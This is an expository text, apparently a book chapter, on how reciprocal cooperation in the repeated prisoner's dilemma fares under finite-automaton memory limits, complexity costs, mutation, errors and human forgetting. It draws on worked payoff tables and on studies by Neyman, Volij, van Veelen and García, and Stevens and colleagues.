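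To gain those 2 points, the automaton has to count the rounds up to 100, because its partner cooperates every time and the partner's moves don't show which round it is. Counting takes a separate state for each round, or 100 in all, so an automaton limited to 99 states can't do it.

But an automaton can exploit the ending with fewer states. With 50 states, it can count to 50 twice and defect in rounds 50 and 100. The first defection loses it 1 point, since it earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, and the second gains it 2.

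| Strategy against TFT | Total over 100 rounds | States |
|---|---|---|
| AllD | 104 | 1 |
| AllC | 300 | 1 |
| TFT | 300 | 2 |
| Defect in rounds 50 and 100 | 301 | 50 |
| Defect only in round 100 | 302 | 100 |

No automaton with fewer than 50 states can earn more than 300 against TFT. If players are limited to 49 states or fewer, two TFT players are therefore in equilibrium, even though both know exactly how long the game will last.

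Deducting points for each state has a different effect from capping the number of states. Defecting only in the last round takes 98 more states than TFT and earns 2 more points, so it stops being profitable once the deduction per state exceeds 2/98, or about 0.020 points for the whole game. The 50-state automaton stops being profitable above 1/48, or about 0.021. But the same deduction makes AllC better than TFT, because AllC earns the same 300 points with one state fewer. A cap prevents players from counting to the end but gives them no reason to drop TFT's punishment state, since states below the cap carry no deduction.

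Players who lose points for each state they use can still cooperate to the end if they begin by using their punishment states, as Showoff players do. With these payoffs, a single opening defection is not enough, because AllD would earn 300 against such a player, while two such players earn only 298 each. A three-state automaton can open with two defections and return to the beginning whenever its partner departs from the pattern. Two players with this automaton earn 296 each, while AllD earns only 232 against it. The only way to earn more is to defect in round 100 alone, which gains 2 points but requires 96 extra states. A deduction slightly above 0.02 points per state is therefore enough to keep both players cooperating through the last round.

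Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation is possible with much higher ceilings on the number of states than the ones in this example. For any whole number K, if the number of rounds, T, is large enough and both ceilings lie between T^(1/K) and T^K, the game has an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/K of full cooperation. With K = 3, for example, each player may have as many as T³ states, far more than they need to count to T.

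TFT would not be safe from late defection at such ceilings, so something has to use up the automata's spare states. According to Rubinstein, Neyman's solution is a long opening string of moves that acts as "a password to heaven". A player must produce the string to reach the cooperative part of the game, and doing so takes so many of its automaton's states that too few remain to identify the point near the end when defection would be advantageous.

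### Larger and unequal limits

The two players don't need similar ceilings. According to Neyman, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in 1994 that outcomes such as mutual cooperation remain possible as long as the smaller ceiling grows less than exponentially with the length of the game, however many states the other player has. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends this kind of result to all the payoffs the folk theorem allows, provided both ceilings are at least as large as the number of rounds.

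If the limits on both players' automaton sizes grow exponentially with the length of the game, they eventually stop restricting the players. In a 100-round game, an automaton with 2^100 − 1 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30, can have a different state for every sequence of moves its partner might have made. It can therefore play any strategy, so the players again defect in every round.

That number is very large, but it corresponds to only 100 bits of memory. Counting to 100 takes seven bits, and six are enough for the 49 states that keep TFT safe. A limit that low would be implausible for storage in almost any animal with a brain, but it is more believable for counting, given how imprecisely laboratory rats count. Animals rarely know in advance which meeting will be their last, though, so this benefit of a limited memory probably matters little to them.

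A player with more memory might also be able to exploit one with less. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied this in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A player who can predict the opponent's next choice wins every time. Ben-Porath found that the advantage of a larger memory disappears as both players' memory limits grow, even if one limit is a fixed power of the other, such as its square or cube.

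The player with the smaller memory can protect itself by choosing a sequence of n moves at random and repeating it. There are 2^n such sequences, so when n is large, an opponent with n² or n³ states can prepare for only a tiny fraction of them. An opponent whose number of states is a large enough exponential function of n can keep guessing until it finds the pattern, and then win every round.

This danger hardly arises in the prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, a player can always secure 0 by defecting, however much its partner remembers. The partner can also hold it to 0 by defecting, so extra memory doesn't make the punishment harsher. For infinitely repeated games that aren't zero-sum, Ben-Porath's results imply that all the payoffs allowed by the folk theorem remain possible unless one player's memory limit is exponentially larger than the other's. Two reciprocators with quite different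 memory limits can therefore still cooperate.

### Finding an equilibrium

None of these models includes the effort of working out which automata form an equilibrium. In *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2010), Christian Borgs and colleagues argued that this can be intractable with three or more players, even though the folk theorem makes it look as easy as agreeing on a pattern of moves and threatening to punish anyone who departs from it. Two players may have to coordinate to punish a third, and finding the moves that hurt the third player most can itself be a very hard problem.

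Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, replied that the problem becomes manageable if the players' computing power is limited too. They model the players as polynomial-time programs that carry information from one round to the next. If secure public-key encryption exists, an algorithm can then find, in polynomial time, an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Encryption lets two players coordinate a punishment in secret, but only because their opponent lacks the computing power to break the code and predict their moves.

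Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma don't face this difficulty. Each can punish the other simply by defecting, and one can check by hand that a pair of Showoff automata is in equilibrium.

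## Evolution when complex strategies cost more

An evolving population can lose an unused punishment state even if nobody works out, as rational players would, that it will never be needed. If each state lowers a strategy's payoff, a strategy with a spare state earns slightly less than the same strategy without it, and therefore leaves slightly fewer offspring. How much this matters depends on what the other players do, because the ability to punish is useful only when somebody defects.

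Suppose TFT costs its user k = 0.1 points per relationship, AllC and AllD cost nothing, and partners expect r = 10 rounds together. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's total payoffs are:

| Player's strategy | Partner plays AllD | Partner plays TFT | Partner plays AllC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| TFT | −1.1 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| AllC | −10 | 20 | 20 |

The price takes half a percent of what two TFT players earn from each other. It also makes little difference to whether TFT can spread among defectors. In a population of TFT and AllD, TFT earns more once its share exceeds

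(c + k)/((b − c)(r − 1)) = 1.1/18,

or about 6.1 percent, compared with 5.6 percent when k is zero.

The comparison with AllC is more sensitive. TFT earns 8.9 points more than AllC from each AllD partner and 0.1 less from everyone else, so it does better only if AllD's share of the population exceeds

k/(c(r − 1)) = 0.1/9,

or about 1.1 percent. That is not many defectors, but TFT tends to eliminate them. When nearly everyone plays TFT, an AllD player earns 3 points per relationship while the others earn about 20. If the number of offspring is proportional to payoff, AllD's share falls by about 85 percent each generation. Nearly one newborn in a hundred would have to be a new AllD mutant to keep the share at 1.1 percent.

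Once the defectors are gone, AllC gains on TFT by about 0.5 percent per generation, so it takes roughly 1,000 generations to grow from 1 percent of the population to 63 percent, where AllD can invade. A small fitness penalty for TFT's complexity therefore barely reduces the gains from cooperation, but it steadily replaces TFT with AllC.

### Three answers about which strategies are stable

Theorists have reached three quite different conclusions about which strategies are stable when complexity carries a very small penalty. All three studies used automata that play an endless game, and favored automata with fewer states. Binmore and Samuelson (1991; journal version 1992), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, found that only outcomes with the highest total payoff survive, which in the prisoner's dilemma means full cooperation after an opening phase. Volij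 (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, found that only AllD is stable. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, found a wide range of stable outcomes, from no cooperation to full cooperation.

The papers disagree partly because they compare payoff and simplicity in different orders. Suppose a few TFT players enter a population of AllD. In an endless game the first round doesn't affect the average payoff, so TFT and AllD both average 0 against AllD. Against TFT, TFT averages 2 and AllD averages 0. But TFT is less simple, because it has one more state than AllD.

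Binmore and Samuelson compare payoffs against the common strategy first, then payoffs against the rare one, and count states only if both are equal. TFT ties on the first comparison and does better on the second, so it can invade. Volij compares payoffs against the common strategy and then the number of states. TFT ties on payoffs but has more states, so it cannot invade, and the 2 points it earns against itself are not counted.

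Cooper subtracts a fixed amount k for each state. If TFT players make up a share ε of the population, they gain an average of 2ε per round by meeting each other but lose k in every relationship, so they do better than AllD players only when ε exceeds k/2. However small k is, a sufficiently rare mutant does worse than AllD and cannot invade. AllD is therefore stable in Cooper's model, as it is in Volij's.

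Cooper's model requires neutral stability, which allows a rare strategy to do as well as the common one, whereas Volij's requires evolutionary stability, which doesn't. The Showoff automaton of the previous section, which Binmore and Samuelson call Tat-for-Tit, illustrates the difference. Its transitions can be changed so that after its opening defection it cooperates for ever, whatever the partner does. This "toothless" copy has the same two states, makes the same moves against Tat-for-Tit, and earns the same.

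| Model | Order of comparison | Ties allowed? | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binmore and Samuelson | Payoff against common strategy, payoff against rare strategy, states | Yes | Only full cooperation after an opening phase |
| Volij | Payoff against common strategy, states, payoff against rare strategy | No | Only AllD |
| Cooper | Payoff minus k per state | Yes | Anything from AllD to full cooperation |

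Tat-for-Tit's toothless copy makes it fail Volij's test but not Cooper's. Volij also asked whether a group of equivalent strategies could be stable together even if no member is stable alone. No cooperative group can be, because every cooperative equilibrium automaton has a toothless copy of the same size, which AllD exploits. AllD is therefore the only stable strategy. Volij concluded that he and Cooper disagree because they define stability differently, not because they use different kinds of cost. Neutral stability allows a wide range of outcomes even when the number of states serves only to break ties.

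Volij had a different objection to Binmore and Samuelson's ordering, which he illustrated with two automata. The larger, with three states, cooperates until its partner defects for the second time and then defects for ever. The smaller, with two states, defects until its partner cooperates and then cooperates for ever. Either one averages the full cooperative payoff against the larger automaton, so if everybody uses the larger, a player would gain by switching to the smaller, simpler one. But two of the smaller automata never start cooperating with each other. Once a few players have switched, the smaller automata occasionally meet and earn less, so Binmore and Samuelson's ordering, which puts payoff before simplicity, favours the larger again. A strategy can therefore pass their test for stability even though each of its users would prefer to switch.

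Stability tests of this kind consider one invader at a time. In *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, Schlag (1993) instead tracked mixed populations using the replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average. He reduced a strategy's payoff for each state in its automaton and used slightly different payoffs for the game: 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting a cooperator, −1 for being exploited and 0 for mutual defection.

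AllD again came out as the only single strategy that withstands every small invasion, for the same reason as in Volij's proof. But Schlag found that Tat-for-Tit can persist if a third type is present, even at a very low frequency. This opportunist has three states. It keeps defecting against a partner that doesn't retaliate and settles into cooperation with one that does. At δ = 0.9 and before any charge for states, average payoffs per round are:

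| Player's strategy | Partner plays Tat-for-Tit | Partner is toothless | Partner is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tat-for-Tit | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Toothless copy | 2.7 | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Opportunist | 2.6 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

When toothless copies become common, opportunists increase, which reduces the toothless copies much more than it reduces Tat-for-Tit. The opportunists then decline too, because they earn slightly less against Tat-for-Tit than Tat-for-Tit earns against itself. A few exploiters thus protect cooperation by making retaliation worthwhile, just as a few AllD players make TFT better than AllC. Schlag also found that AllD's resistance to invasion vanishes as players become very patient and the payoff deducted for each state becomes very small, while Tat-for-Tit and its copies remain resistant.

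### Why stable cooperation starts with defection

Van Veelen and García extended Cooper's analysis to relationships that end. In their 2012 working paper, a player who uses strategy S against strategy T has fitness

Π(S,T) − k|S|,

where Π is the average payoff per round, weighted by the chance that the round takes place, and |S| is the number of states. Their payoffs are those of the donation game with c added to each, so with b = 3 and c = 1 they are 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 0 and −1. This doesn't affect any comparison between strategies. Their k applies to every round, so at δ = 0.9 a k of 0.01 makes TFT's second state cost 0.1 points per relationship, as in the example above.

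They proved that if k is above zero, any cooperative strategy that is neutrally stable must defect in the first round. The proof tracks the payoff a partner can still expect from the rest of the relationship. If some defection lies ahead, each round of mutual cooperation brings the defection one round closer, so the expected payoff falls. It rises after a round of mutual defection, because that round is over.

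A stable strategy cannot open by cooperating. It can have no spare states, so it has to punish a defection by moving to a state that the pair would pass through anyway. If it opened by cooperating, the state with the worst prospects would have to come directly after a round of cooperation. A partner would gain by defecting in that round, because the worst state was coming next anyway and no harsher punishment would be available. A strategy that opens with a defection avoids this problem, because its first state is the worst one and it can punish by starting again.

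A strategy may need more than one opening defection. If it defects n times and then cooperates for good, starting again whenever the partner departs from the pattern, two players who use it earn δⁿ(b − c) per round in donation-game payoffs. For small enough k, it is neutrally stable when

(1 − δ)b/(1 − δⁿ⁺¹) < b − c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, one opening defection is enough if δ is above 0.5, and two are enough if it is above about 0.37. As the opening gets longer, the required δ falls toward c/b, the usual threshold for TFT. When b is exactly 2c, one defection is not enough however long relationships last. Delaying cooperation also lowers the payoff. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, each player earns 18, 16.2 or 14.6 points per relationship with one, two or three opening defections, compared with 20 for cooperation from the start.

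AllD is better protected than any of these strategies. Van Veelen and García proved that it has a uniform invasion barrier, which is a minimum share of the population that every possible mutant must exceed before it can spread. For a mutant S that first cooperates in round n, the barrier is at least

[(1/δ − 1)c + (|S| − 1)k/δⁿ]/(b − c).

TFT has two states and cooperates in round 1, so at δ = 0.9 and k = 0.01 its barrier is 6.1 percent, as in the example. Automata that have more states or wait longer before cooperating face higher barriers. Cooperative strategies have no such protection against sequences of mutants, because copies that don't punish defection can drift in and then allow AllD to invade.

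### What simulated populations do

Van Veelen and García ran simulations with k set at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0, and measured how often players cooperated. Cooperation increased gradually as k fell, approaching the level they found at k = 0. If AllD alone has a barrier, one might instead expect defection to dominate whenever complexity has any cost.

The explanation is that an almost neutral mutant can first replace some of the AllD population, which lets a cooperative strategy invade without exceeding AllD's barrier on its own. One such mutant is suspicious TFT, which defects first and then copies its partner. Among defectors it always defects, so with the complexity cost in the example it earns only 0.1 less per relationship than AllD and can become common by chance. Once it makes up about 11 percent of the population, tit-for-two-tats can spread. Tit-for-two-tats loses about 2 points to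 each AllD partner but gains 17 from each suspicious TFT partner, which starts cooperating once its partner does.

A complexity cost makes paths into cooperation less likely, because the mutants that lead there usually need extra states. It also makes paths out of cooperation more likely, since these usually require no extra states and often remove some. According to Van Veelen and García, this is why even a small cost lowers average cooperation.

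At k = 0.1, the simulations showed almost no cooperation, even in games that never ended. A charge of 0.1 per round is only 5 percent of the 2 points that mutual cooperation earns, far less than it would take to make tit-for-tat score lower than a rare defector.

Removing the payoff deduction for complexity didn't bring full cooperation either. In endless games, Binmore and Samuelson's test suggests that it should, because a mutant can probe its partner, learn how to respond, and cooperate fully with its own kind. But some partially cooperative strategies punish any probe forever. This punishment requires states that normally go unused, so a deduction for complexity puts these strategies at a disadvantage, which disappears as the deduction, k, approaches zero.

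Van Veelen and García also found less cooperation in larger populations when they varied the size from 2 to 1,024 players, with k fixed at 0.01 and δ at 0.85. Chance can easily outweigh a tiny disadvantage in a small population but rarely does in a large one. In the standard Moran model, one individual at a time reproduces and its offspring replaces another. A mutant with 1 percent lower fitness than the rest is 96 percent as likely as a neutral mutant to take over a population of 10, but only about 0.04 percent as likely to take over a population of 1,000.

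Van Veelen and García used this to reconcile the earlier stability results. Binmore and Samuelson's ordering suits small populations and very low complexity costs, where mutants can become common enough for their encounters with each other to matter, while Volij's suits large populations and higher costs. In their 2019 article, they summarised the outcome as anywhere between no cooperation and the level reached when complexity has no cost. Using the theory to predict whether a particular species should cooperate therefore requires estimates of k and the population size.

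### Cycles that spend most of their time at tit-for-tat

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied AllD, TFT and AllC in finite populations, with a fixed complexity cost for TFT. They found that the population cycles from AllD to TFT, then to AllC, and back to AllD. AllD is the only strict equilibrium in this game, meaning the only strategy where a player who switches alone does worse. Even so, the population can spend almost all its time at TFT.

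The population spends the most time at the stages that are hardest to leave. AllC doesn't last once defectors appear, since AllD earns 30 points from each AllC partner. In a small population, AllD may not last long either. With the payoffs in the example and 20 players, TFT earns more than AllD as soon as three players use it, and it can easily reach three by chance. AllC's advantage over TFT is only 0.1 points, so the step from TFT to AllC is slow. In a population of 1,000, TFT earns more than AllD only once 63 players use it. It seldom reaches 63 by chance, so the population spends most of its time defecting.

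Imhof and colleagues give TFT a fixed cost however long the relationship lasts, whereas van Veelen and García apply a cost in every round. With a fixed cost, longer relationships favour TFT both by spreading the cost over more rounds and by making its first-round loss to AllD less important. If the cost comes from storing or using information in every round, longer relationships reduce only the importance of the first-round loss.

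Limiting the model to three strategies also favours cooperation. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that two of the three are cooperative, so when selection is weak and chance mostly determines what spreads, this alone makes cooperators more common. They simulated populations of 20 without a cost for TFT and compared these three strategies with the full set of strategies that respond to the partner's last move. Cooperation still evolved with the full set, but at a somewhat lower level. The cycle is therefore probably real, but the three-strategy model's estimate of the share of time spent at TFT is less certain.

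Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked whether the same three strategies would cycle in an infinitely large population, where chance plays no part. In their model the game never ends, and a player averages 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Without mutation, almost every starting population ends up as a mixture of TFT and AllC if nothing is deducted from TFT's payoff for its complexity. With any deduction, however small, AllD takes over completely.

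Mutation can prevent this. For some combinations of mutation rate and cost, the population settles into a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of strategy proportions that nearby populations also approach. The cycle always runs from AllD towards TFT, then AllC, then back towards AllD. Toupo and colleagues found that one-way mutation from any one of these strategies to any other is enough to produce such cycles, even mutation from TFT to AllC, which directly removes TFT players.

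In that case the outcome also depends on where the population starts. If the cost and mutation rate are both high, AllD takes over from almost every starting point. At other values, the population can cycle or settle at a steady mixture of all three strategies, but a population that starts close enough to pure AllD stays there. The cycles show how substantial cooperation can continue despite the cost, but they don't explain how it would first arise among defectors.

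*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that intermediate mutation rates lead to high cooperation even when b is only slightly larger than c. New variants make defectors less stable, and diverse communities of cooperators resist invasion better than uniform ones. In the worked example, mutation could similarly help TFT by replacing the defectors that selection removes. Mutation would have to be frequent, because about one newborn in a hundred would need to play AllD. If strategies spread by imitation, occasional experimentation would be a more plausible source of that many defectors than genetic mutation.

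### Mistakes that keep punishment in use

All of this assumes that players always carry out the moves they intend. But an animal that intends to help may fail, and its partner will then use a punishment state that would otherwise stay idle. Such errors might seem to solve the problem, because a reciprocator could no longer drop that state and become AllC without changing how it plays.

For TFT, mistakes actually make matters worse. Suppose 1 percent of intended moves come out as the opposite. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the expected payoffs per relationship, before any price for complexity, are:

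| Common strategy | Its users earn | A rare AllC player earns |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 18.3 | 19.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 19.5 | 15.9 |

After a mistake, two TFT players take turns retaliating, while an AllC player ends the retaliation by cooperating. AllC therefore scores 1.2 points more than TFT, twelve times the cost in the example. Baek and colleagues found the same pattern in populations of 100. A single TFT player had a 1.3 percent chance of taking over a population of AllD players, slightly better than the 1 percent expected by chance, but AllC could then easily invade TFT.

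Win-stay, lose-shift does well because it recovers from mistakes quickly and takes advantage of AllC. If it defects against AllC by accident, it earns 3 points and keeps defecting, and AllC never retaliates. Two players who both use win-stay, lose-shift defect together once after a mistake and then resume cooperating. If having a second state lowers the strategy's payoff by 0.1 points per relationship, its gains against AllC make up for this once players make about one mistake in 5,000 moves.

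The objection therefore works for win-stay, lose-shift, but only if b is more than 2c, because otherwise the strategy can't resist AllD. In a population of AllD and win-stay, lose-shift with the same price and no mistakes, win-stay, lose-shift also needs a share of about 57 percent before it earns more than AllD, while TFT needs only 6.1 percent. Win-stay, lose-shift can keep AllC out, which TFT can't, but it needs some other strategy to reduce the number of defectors first.

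Stability analyses that allow for players' mistakes can give very different results from Volij's. According to him, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1990 that, under a particular assumption about how players reason about mistakes, full cooperation can be the only evolutionarily stable outcome.

Occasional mistakes can make a punishment state worth its added complexity, but frequent ones take away much of its value because they make a partner's behaviour a poor guide to its strategy. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, simulated automata that sometimes made the wrong move and sometimes misread their partner's. As errors became more common, the surviving automata had fewer states, cooperated less and tolerated fewer defections. Above a certain error rate, they converged on AllD.

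### Spreading a fixed cost

A second objection is that much of the cost of reciprocity may go into an ability that the individual builds once and uses with every partner. Suppose the 0.1 points cover a lifetime's use of TFT with 20 partners. The cost per relationship is then 0.005, and TFT does better than AllC once AllD's share exceeds about 0.06 percent. In a population of 1,000, one defector would be enough. If there are no defectors, AllC still has the advantage, but it would need about 20,000 generations instead of 1,000 to grow from 1 percent to the point where AllD can invade. Over that time, chance or a change in the environment could easily matter more than the cost of TFT.

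Only the fixed part of the cost is shared across relationships. A player with twenty partners also needs twenty records and has to match each one to the right individual. If matching and retrieval make up most of the cost, adding partners may not lower the cost per relationship.

Using one ability in many different situations also spreads its cost. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton modelled this in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. Their games are played once, and each player's action raises or lowers the other's payoff. A player can either use a fixed action or calculate the best response according to its preferences, which may include concern for the other player or spite towards it.

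In a single game, any extra cost of calculating, however small, makes a fixed action the only stable strategy. Across several games, a player with fixed actions may need a different one for each, while a calculating player can apply the same preferences to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assigned a cost to each separate action a player stored and a single cost to the ability to calculate. They simulated populations of ten players who faced two games. When the cost per stored action was high enough, the calculating strategy nearly always won. Fixed actions won when the two games were very similar or when one of them was extremely rare, because a single action then worked well enough.

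The calculating strategy won reliably only when each stored action cost 100 to 200 times as much as the ability to calculate. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistic, but defend it by distinguishing the one-off cost of developing a general ability from the repeated cost of learning what to do in each situation and recognising when to do it. Cooper had similarly argued that start-up costs may serve only to break ties, while costs that arise with each use should count as definite amounts.

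The model doesn't include repeated games or TFT, but its reasoning suggests when a general rule for reciprocity could be worth its cost. TFT could cost less than learning a separate fixed response to every partner, such as "help this one, refuse that one". But AllC treats every partner alike, so it doesn't require learning separate responses either. Spreading TFT's cost over many partners or situations therefore gives it an advantage over AllC only where there are enough defectors to make helping everyone a mistake.

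## Forgetting what each partner did

A reciprocator can misremember even if memory has no cost. The harm depends on how often this happens and what the player does when its memory fails. In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) measured how often people forget what their partners did, then simulated populations of players who forget just as often.

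### How well people remember a partner's last move

The participants were 216 young adults from Berlin universities. Each saw a series of simulated partners, shown as a photograph with a name and an action, such as "Ulrich cooperates". In later rounds the same partners reappeared in random order. Each time, the participant had ten seconds to recall what that partner had done last, and then saw what the partner did next. A correct answer earned 5 euro cents. The task required remembering only each partner's last move, which is all that TFT uses. Because the partners cooperated or defected at random, guessing gave the right answer half the time.

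People made errors in 9.5 percent of trials when they tracked 5 partners, 22.5 percent with 10, and 24.0 percent with 15. Half of all guesses are right, so someone who remembered about half the moves and guessed the rest would also make errors in about 24 percent of trials.

The number of rounds with each partner varied from 5 to 15 but made no difference. Errors rose over the first three or four rounds and then fell, perhaps because people found tricks for remembering. Some added a letter to the name of anyone who cooperated, so that Tim became "Timk". One participant imagined being in a gang with the cooperators and tried to dislike the "traitors".

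Meetings with other partners did much more damage. When the same partner appeared twice in a row, people were wrong less than 10 percent of the time, and a single meeting with someone else in between doubled the error rate. For the groups of 10 and 15, Stevens and colleagues fitted the curve

error = 1 − 0.92(1 + n)^(−0.08),

where n is the number of meetings with others since the last one with this partner. This gives 8 percent at n = 0, 19 percent at n = 4 and 23 percent at n = 9. For groups of five, the constants are 0.96 and 0.04, which gives 4 percent at n = 0 and 10 percent at n = 4.

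After four intervening meetings, people with more than five partners made almost twice as many errors as people with five. So a longer wait between meetings can't fully explain why having more partners leads to more errors. People with ten partners also have to keep ten current moves apart instead of five.

### What false memories do to tit-for-tat

Suppose two TFT players each remember the opposite of what the other did with probability e. Let x_t be the chance that a player cooperates in round t. A player cooperates in the next round if its partner cooperated and it remembers correctly, or if its partner defected and it remembers wrongly, so

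x_(t+1) = (1 − e)x_t + e(1 − x_t).

Both players cooperate in the first round, so x_1 = 1 and

x_t = (1 + (1 − 2e)^(t−1))/2.

The second term shrinks every round, so two TFT players who play long enough end up cooperating half the time, however small e is. This happens because a false memory can end mutual cooperation as easily as mutual defection. In the tenth round, cooperation is still at 92 percent with e = 0.01 but has fallen to 50 percent with e = 0.225.

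The simulations described below used ten rounds and the same payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) as the earlier 100-round example. With those payoffs, false memories have these effects:

| Error rate e | Average cooperation between two TFT players | Each TFT player earns | AllD earns against TFT | Share TFT needs to beat AllD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30.0 | 14.0 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 29.5 | 14.4 | 7% |
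| 0.10 | 72% | 26.3 | 17.6 | 18% |
| 0.225 | 61% | 24.4 | 22.1 | 57% |

Even at the error rate of people with ten partners, TFT players earn slightly more from each other than a lone AllD player earns from them. Forgetting helps defectors because TFT players sometimes remember them as cooperators and also earn less from each other. In the last row of the table, the two payoffs are almost equal, and TFT has an advantage over AllD only when it makes up more than half of a population containing both.

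Forgiveness is the usual way to stop retaliation that starts by mistake, but it works less well when the mistakes are in memory. With perfect memory, players using generous TFT with q = 1/3 earn 30 from each other, and AllD earns 26 from them. With e = 0.225, two generous players still cooperate about 80 percent of the time over ten rounds. However, they now help a defector in 48 percent of the rounds after the first, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by mistake. AllD earns 31.4 from them, while they earn only 27.6 from each other. The two payoffs are about equal when e is slightly above 0.10, so this much generosity lets AllD earn more than the generous players earn from each other with ten partners, but not with five.

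### Populations that forget

Stevens and colleagues started each simulation with 99 players, 11 for each of nine strategies. The strategies were AllC, AllD, TFT, generous TFT, contrite TFT, tit-for-two-tats, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and random choice. Contrite TFT keeps track of its own mistaken defections and accepts the retaliation they provoke without defecting in return. Each player met ten partners for ten rounds each, and strategies that earned more left more copies in the next generation. A run ended when all players used the same strategy.

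When players forgot according to the curve for larger groups, AllD won 83.0 percent of 1,000 runs and grim trigger won the other 17.0 percent, and 6.2 percent of moves were cooperative. With the curve for groups of five, AllD won 74.5 percent of runs and grim trigger won 24.5 percent, and 12.8 percent of moves were cooperative.

Grim trigger's victories brought little cooperation because one false memory makes it defect for good. At e = 0.225, two grim trigger players get through ten rounds without a false memory in only about one in a hundred relationships. TFT and AllD started in equal numbers, so at this error rate AllD would have been slightly ahead even if no other strategies had been present. AllD could also exploit AllC and the random players.

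Stevens and colleagues separately calculated how each strategy does in a population where almost everyone uses another. AllD was evolutionarily stable at every error rate, but contrite TFT was also stable at error rates up to 17 percent. People with five partners make errors at well below that rate, so they could sustain cooperation if contrite TFT were already common. It seldom became common in the simulations, where it started with one ninth of the population. Stevens and colleagues advise caution about the payoffs for contrite TFT, which came from simulated games.

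The result may also depend on which nine strategies were included. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues examined every strategy that a one- or two-state automaton can play in a noisy game where players take turns. AllD and grim trigger were again equilibria, but so was a cooperative mixture dominated by a strategy called Forgiver, which answers a defection with one defection of its own and then tries cooperating again. None of the nine strategies does quite this. Forgiver's success doesn't show that it could cope with human forgetting, but it makes the failure of TFT and its relatives weak evidence about reciprocity in general.

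*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) also finds that results depend on which strategies players can use. When deterministic strategies respond only to the partner's last move, any mistakes in carrying out moves stop repetition from favouring cooperation. If strategies can also respond to the player's own last move, repetition still favours cooperation when mistakes are rare. The partner sees these mistakes, whereas a false memory is private until the player acts on it.

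### Remembering what kind of partner someone is

In the recall task, a partner's last action did not predict its next one. Real acquaintances are more consistent, and a generous friend usually stays generous. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial and that real events are easier to remember when they matter more. A spouse's infidelity, for example, is easier to remember than a held door. Schweinfurth and Call also list distinctive encounters among the factors that reduce the memory demands of reciprocity. In other respects the task was too easy. Lists of Christmas card recipients in England suggest social networks of around 125 people, and months may pass between favours.

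Memory was much better in an experiment where each partner behaved consistently. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* (Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens, 2011), 126 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of 20 computer partners. Some partners always defected and the others played tit-for-tat. Defectors made up 20, 50 or 80 percent of the partners, depending on the group. Participants did not know that a memory test would follow. Ten minutes later, and again after about a week, they saw the 20 familiar faces mixed with 20 new ones and had to say which they had met and which of those were cooperators.

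Participants recognised 99 percent of the old faces after ten minutes and 98 percent after a week. Failure to recognise partners is therefore unlikely to explain the errors in the recall task, at least for partners met several times. The difficulty seems to be matching each face to that partner's latest move, which requires a new memory after every meeting.

A partner's type needs no such updating. Cooperation with the TFT partners rose from 41 percent in the first round to 71 percent in the tenth, and was 73 percent when the participants returned a week later. The main results exclude 27 people who hardly ever cooperated with TFT partners and so had little chance to learn that those partners were cooperative, but Volstorf and colleagues found that including them did not change the results dramatically.

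The experiment also tested the popular idea that people remember cheats, or defectors, especially well. Participants did so only when defectors were rare. When defectors made up a fifth of the partners, 89 percent of participants remembered them better than cooperators, but when cooperators made up a fifth, 93 percent remembered the cooperators better. Volstorf and colleagues suggest that people save effort by remembering the exceptions and inferring the rest. With four defectors among 20 partners, a person using this strategy would need to remember only the four defectors.

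Such a list also changes the effect of forgetting. If most partners cooperate, a player assumes that anyone they can't place is a cooperator and helps them. Forgotten defectors get help they don't deserve, but forgetting doesn't cause the player to retaliate against cooperators. If most partners defect, the player assumes that a forgotten cooperator is a defector and refuses to help. Remembering exceptions should therefore do more to preserve cooperation where it is already common than to help it get started. Many participants in the recall task reported trying this strategy, but it would have been of little use there because about half of the partners had cooperated at any time.

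Another possibility is that the recall task gave people too little reason to care. In *Is Cooperative Memory Special?*, Winke and Stevens (2017) repeated the task with ten partners and changed the story and the payments. In one version, the partners were classmates who either helped prepare a joint presentation or left the participant to do all the work. In the other, the partners either read a newspaper at breakfast or didn't. People recalled 80.9 percent of the actions in the first version and 81.4 percent in the second.

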